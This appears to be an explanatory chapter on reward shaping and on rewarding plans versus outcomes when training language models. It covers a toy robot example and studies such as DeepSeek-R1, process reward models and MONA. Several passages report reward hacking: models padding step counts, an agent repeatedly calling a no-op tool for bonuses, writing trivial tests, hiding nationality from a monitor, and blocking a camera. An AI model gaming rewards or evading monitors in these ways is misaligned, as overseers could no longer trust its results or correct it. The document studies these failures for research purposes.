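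Suppose the robot can look only one move ahead. If the only reward is 4 at G, it has no reason to prefer A or C when it is at S, or S or B when it is at A. If it breaks ties at random, it takes three moves on average to reach G. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for entering C, the robot goes from S to C to G, which takes two moves.

The added reward helps the limited robot, but it would stop a robot that looks all the way ahead from ever reaching G. Going back and forth between S and C returns about 5.26, while going to G returns only 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A designer could not see either effect from the reward function alone, and one who upgraded the robot's planner without checking its arrival times would make the robot worse.

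Potentials can also help a planner that adds up rewards for only n moves. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then doesn't cancel, so the potential acts as an estimate of later rewards. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for S, A and B, a robot that looks one move ahead from S goes to A, as the plan recommends. A robot that looks two moves ahead compares 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 for reaching B with 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for reaching G through C, so it takes the shorter route.

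Sorg and colleagues developed an algorithm that adjusts the agent's reward while the agent is working. After each step, it uses the objective reward received to change the agent's reward in the direction that should earn more objective reward. They tested it on a simulated bird that looks for worms in a small world with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

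The worm is never more than six steps away, so a bird that planned six steps ahead already did as well as possible with the objective reward, and changing its reward didn't help. Birds that planned fewer steps ahead often couldn't plan a full route to the worm, and they ate many more worms after the algorithm adjusted their rewards. When the algorithm could set a separate reward for every combination of situation and action, birds at every planning depth approached the best possible result. A simpler reward, which included bonuses for places the bird hadn't visited recently, worked faster for birds that planned three to five steps ahead but wasn't enough for those that planned fewer.

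Sorg and colleagues also gave the birds a false map that left out the walls between corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but birds with the detailed rewards eventually reached the best result at every planning depth shown. The adjusted rewards compensated for the error in the map, so they would probably be wrong for a bird with a correct map.

The algorithm can make these corrections only because it keeps receiving the objective reward, which here is the number of worms eaten. If the designer had replaced that reward with bonuses for visiting corridors, the algorithm could have made the bird better at collecting bonuses, but it would have had no measure of whether the bird was eating.

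## Rewards for intermediate steps in training language models

Developers who use rewards to train a language model also have to choose between rewarding the goal and rewarding the steps towards it. The training can be described as an MDP in which the state is all the text so far, including any tool results, and an action is the next piece of text, such as a line of reasoning or a command to a tool. Because the state contains the whole history, a reward can depend on earlier steps without the counter that the robot needed. The goal might be the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and the plan might be a worked solution, a list of milestones or a record of how an expert did the task.

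The table compares four kinds of reward, with the robot's move from S to C as an example:

| Scheme | What earns reward | What the developer supplies | Reward for moving from S to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | A correct final result | A way to check results | None until the robot reaches G |
| Step grader | A step that the grader judges to be good | A trained grader | Probably high, since C leads to G |
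| Similarity to an expert | A step that resembles the expert's | Expert solutions | Low, if the expert went through A |
| Milestones or rubric | An item on a list | The list | None, unless C is on the list |

### Paying for the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with outcome rewards. An early version, R1-Zero, received one reward when a program found that its answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer or that its code passed test cases. It received a second reward, with the same weight, for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

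DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It also avoided trained reward models for these tasks, whether they graded answers or steps, because it had seen models learn to exploit them and because retraining them takes substantial resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of the project, adds that DeepSeek tried step graders early on and gave them up. The developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct.

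R1-Zero's reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance. This reward concerns how the model reasons, but it isn't a plan reward, because readable reasoning was one of the developers' goals. They also began training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Like the initial estimates in the previous section, these examples gave the learner a better start without adding to the reward.

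Outcome rewards work only if the model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question 16 times and gives each answer an advantage of

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single correct answer among the 16 has an advantage of about 3.87, and each wrong answer has about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. When a wrong answer has a negative advantage, training makes every step that led to it less likely, including the good ones.

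### Judging whether a step is sound

A process reward model is trained to grade individual steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes models that judge whether a step is correct from those that estimate how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. Their grades can differ because a step can be correct without being useful. For example, adding 1 to both sides of an equation is correct but rarely helps solve the equation.

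Both kinds of grader can judge a step without comparing it to a set route. On the robot's map, the move from S to C is possible and leads to G, so both should approve it even if the designer never thought of it. A grader that checks steps against the route S, A, B, G would mark the same move as wrong, and it is the only one of the three that gives a plan reward.

If the reward for each step is a grader's estimate of the chance of success, a model can collect reward by staying close to a solution without finishing. Marklund and colleagues warn about this confusion of reward and value. Rewarding only the change in the estimate avoids the problem, for the same reason that potential-based shaping does.

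Models also learn to exploit the way step scores are combined. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded with the sum of its step scores and learned to write more steps of general thinking and fewer steps working on the solution. When a different formula penalised answers with more steps, the model put everything into one very long step. In other cases it replied "Thank you" or wrote nothing. The paper recommends using the lowest step score instead of the sum, so that extra steps cannot raise the score, and adding a reward for a correct final answer. Even with the final-answer reward, a run with doubled step rewards collapsed after 365 training steps.

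The grader itself can be at fault. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that models trained on step scores alone reached almost perfect scores while their accuracy stayed about the same. It attributes 43% of the gain in reward to style and concludes that current graders mostly detect fluent writing. This is a flawed measurement rather than a hidden plan, and a more accurate grader would correct it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates checks against a known correct result as the hardest to exploit, although a coding agent that can edit its own tests can exploit those too.

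### Similarity to an expert's steps

A developer who has expert solutions can reward a model for resembling them. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, did this for problems that a small model almost never solves, where outcome rewards provide little to learn from. They split each solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, writes some private reasoning, and then writes the next step. Its reward is

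2M / T,

where M is the number of elements that match the expert's step in the same order and T is the total number of elements in both. The reward is −1 if the model uses the wrong format. The private reasoning earns nothing, so the model can think in its own way as long as it takes a similar step.

Applying the formula to the robot's whole route shows how it treats alternatives:

| Route | Matching places | Similarity to S, A, B, G |
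|---|---|---|
| S, A, B, G | 4 | 8/8 = 1 |
| S, A, B, without going on to G | 3 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| S, C, G | 2 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |

An unfinished copy of the plan scores higher than a better route that reaches the goal. Scoring one step at a time doesn't solve this. Every training example starts from the expert's previous steps, so the model never finishes a different solution.

Deng and colleagues nevertheless found that the method helped. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on 1,000 difficult mathematics questions, using solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on four sets of competition-level problems:

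| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.6 |
| Direct imitation of the full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity of each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity of each step, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

The tests counted correct answers, not resemblance to an expert, so this evidence isn't circular. But the differences are small. The seven scores printed for step similarity average 26.9, so either the reported average of 27.6 or one of the scores is wrong. Two of the test sets have only 30 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The gain also depended on discarding examples for which all the model's attempts earned nearly the same reward. Without this filter, step similarity averaged 24.7, about the same as the model scored without further training.

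The method made a larger difference in programming. Deng and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 records of a stronger model fixing software, and rewarded it only for how similar each of its commands was to the stronger model's. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the trained model fixed 14.8% when told which files to edit, compared with 5.8% before training and 8.4% for a model trained by imitation. When it had to find the files itself, it fixed 8.6%, compared with 3.2% before training and 4.2% for the model trained by imitation.

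Rewarding similarity to the expert first and outcomes afterwards limits the harm from a mediocre expert. Imitating the expert helps the model succeed occasionally, and the outcome reward can then favour other solutions that work. The method still requires expert solutions that divide neatly into steps and a model that can already make coherent attempts.

### Milestones and final outcomes

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, reward milestones without prescribing the steps between them. One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating food. With outcome rewards alone, between 39% and 47% of attempts during training completed at least one milestone but failed the task, and so earned nothing.

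In their method, called BEACON, a program detects milestones from changes in the game, such as the agent picking up an object or finishing heating it. Each action leading to a milestone earns

milestone reward × γⁿ,

where n is the number of steps left before the milestone. With their γ of 0.95, an action three steps before it earns about 86% of the milestone reward. The algorithm compares these rewards only among attempts that reached the same milestone. It then adds a separate comparison of which attempts completed the whole task.

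The table gives success rates for a small language model in ALFWorld and in WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop for a product:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Milestones and outcome | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Milestones without the comparison of outcomes | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| Random points in place of milestones, and outcome | 74.2% | 57.6% |

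On the longest ALFWorld tasks, milestones raised the success rate from 53.5% to 92.9%. But with milestone rewards and no comparison of outcomes, the agent did much worse in ALFWorld than with no milestones. Wang and colleagues explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but then lead to failure. In WebShop, reaching the milestones is more closely tied to completing the task, so the comparison mattered less.

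Whether these milestones amount to a plan depends on the task. If someone asks for a heated egg, heating the egg is part of the objective. Picking up the egg is only a means, but the agent cannot do the task without it, so rewarding that step doesn't exclude a better route. Similarly, in the single-path mazes of Zhai and colleagues, every route passed through the same checkpoints. In WebShop, by contrast, the milestones are pages that lead towards the product, and another series of pages might lead there too.

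*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds milestones from the agent's own attempts instead of choosing them beforehand. Its algorithm looks for states that recur in successful attempts and traps that recur in failed ones, and gives more weight to those that predict the outcome reliably. On the robot's map, this could make C a milestone even though the designer had overlooked it, but the robot would first have to reach G through C. If its early successes all went through A and B, the algorithm would initially favour those places instead.

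### A small bonus for every successful action

A rubric assesses a piece of work with several separate scores. *Learning to Present* (Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) used one to train a language model that makes presentations with 14 software tools. The rubric is a weighted average of six scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as layout, content and whether the slides display properly. For one score, another language model tries to guess the topic and audience from the slides alone.

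Most of these scores describe the finished slides, so they form an outcome reward divided into parts. But one part of the content score measures overlap with the research the agent collected. This also rewards the method of looking facts up, since an agent that already knew the right facts could lose points for not researching them.

After each action, the agent's step reward was

new quality − old quality + bonus.

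The bonus was 0.01 for a successful action, 0.1 for finalising the presentation and −0.02 for a failed action. Kumar and Arunachalam describe the formula as potential-based shaping. That description fits the change in quality, which sums to the final quality minus the initial quality, but not the bonus, because nothing cancels the bonus when the agent repeats an action.

The model performed best after 200 training steps, when it scored 0.724 for quality and completed 46 of 48 presentations. After 1,000 steps, it spent all 35 of its turns calling a tool that reviews the presentation. Each call succeeded and earned 0.01 but changed nothing, so the model received a total of 0.35 without making any slides.

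This behaviour resembles the robot circling between A and B, but here the reward function did not make circling the best policy. A presentation with a quality of 0.724 would have earned more than twice as much from the change in quality alone. The learning algorithm contributed to the failure. Training penalised failed actions more heavily than the step formula did, which made the review tool a safe choice. The algorithm also compared only two attempts at a time and rescaled their advantages to +1 and −1, so a difference of 0.01 could count as much as a large difference in quality.

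Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the comparison of only two attempts, and the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model. They recommend penalizing the use of tools that change nothing, or reducing the reward each time the agent uses them.

### Paying for steps only if the task succeeds

Another remedy is to withhold the step rewards unless the agent completes the task. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of an agent that fills in web forms. If it earns a reward for each field, it may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Verma recommends a reward of the form

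goal reward + g × step rewards,

where g is 0 if the agent fails and 1 if it succeeds.

Verma arrived at this advice after training a search agent with a weighted sum of rewards. The agent became cheaper to run and less repetitive, and it based more of its answers on its sources, but fewer of them were correct. Making the extra rewards depend on correctness fixed this. The evidence is one practitioner's experience, reported in a self-published book.

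If every attempt fails, g is always 0 and the agent again has nothing to learn from. Verma therefore applies the condition only to some rewards. Rewards for valid commands and safe behaviour, and penalties for repeating actions, always apply. The agent also earns rewards for progress that a program can verify, such as a field containing the correct value. Only the rewards for extras such as efficiency depend on success. Early in training, g can rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

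On the robot's map, the condition would stop the robot from collecting any reward by circling forever. But if the rewards at A and B were repeatable and R = 5, one extra round before going to G would raise its return from 5.95 to 6.72, so the designer would still need to limit each checkpoint to one reward. Even then, the condition would change neither route's return, because both routes reach G. The plan would still return 5.95 and the route through C only 4.5. Withholding step rewards prevents the agent from collecting them instead of doing the task, but it doesn't correct a poor plan.

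### Approving steps to keep behaviour understandable

DeepSeek did not constrain its model's reasoning, so that the model could discover methods that people had not prescribed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, see this freedom as a danger for future systems. They use the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When a reward only approximates what people want, a strange strategy that earns a high reward may be a discovery or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

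Their method has an overseer judge each step by how useful it is likely to be later. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises

reward now + expected future rewards.

MONA replaces the expected future rewards with the overseer's judgement, so the agent maximises

reward now + overseer's approval.

The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step. The agent has no incentive to prepare for a later reward that the overseer did not foresee.

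Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each move in the plan and 0 for any other move. As shown earlier, circling between A and B then returns about 5.74, compared with 2.71 for following the plan. Under MONA, the robot at B compares only the next rewards, which are 1 for moving to G and 0 for going back to A, so it moves to G.

This approval is a plan reward because it depends on the designer's own route. Farquhar and colleagues also describe an overseer who judges whether a step looks useful without having to know how to finish the task. A designer in this role could look at the map when the robot proposed C and approve the shorter route. The agent might explain its proposal first, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make it easier to get a bad step approved.

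### Experiments with approved steps

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests not used in training. The researchers had prompted the models to start as bad programmers, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to normal use.

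In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the quality of its decisions fell sharply, so the information was getting past the monitor. The MONA model did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing it made no difference. (In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. The penalty was therefore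 probably not what taught the model to evade the monitor.)

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode was supposed to end after one box, but it ended only when the camera detected the box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but at some planning distances it still did well without blocking the camera.

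The approval has to come from a prediction, not from the observed result. In another version of the loan experiment, the approval depended on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The trained model learned to influence the copy's decision, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

### What the safety case costs

A MONA agent will almost always earn less of the stated reward than an agent trained in the ordinary way, because it doesn't optimise the total. It would also struggle to learn a move like AlphaGo's, since the overseer would have to recognise the move's value in advance. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor the systems of 2025 more closely instead of using MONA, and to keep MONA for cases where the stakes are high and people cannot rely on detecting failures.

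MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting the reward in a single step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could write code that just returned the answers its tests checked for. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

A weaker form of the claim about lost information still holds. If developers combine the immediate reward and the approval in a single number, a reader of that number cannot tell which steps the overseer wanted for their own sake. But the agent does not add up future rewards, so it has no incentive to keep repeating a useful step instead of moving on.

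The claim about circular evaluation still applies if developers treat approval as evidence of good results. The programming experiment needed separate tests to establish which model wrote better code. Approval is better evidence that each step made sense to the overseer, which is one of the method's aims.

The claim about frozen beliefs still holds almost completely. An overseer can withdraw approval after learning that someone has locked a door, whereas a fixed reward function stays the same until somebody rewrites it. But the agent can use only strategies whose value the overseer recognises beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit in exchange for behaviour that people can understand. If the robot's designer doesn't see the advantage of going through C, even when the robot proposes it, the robot will keep taking three moves instead of two.
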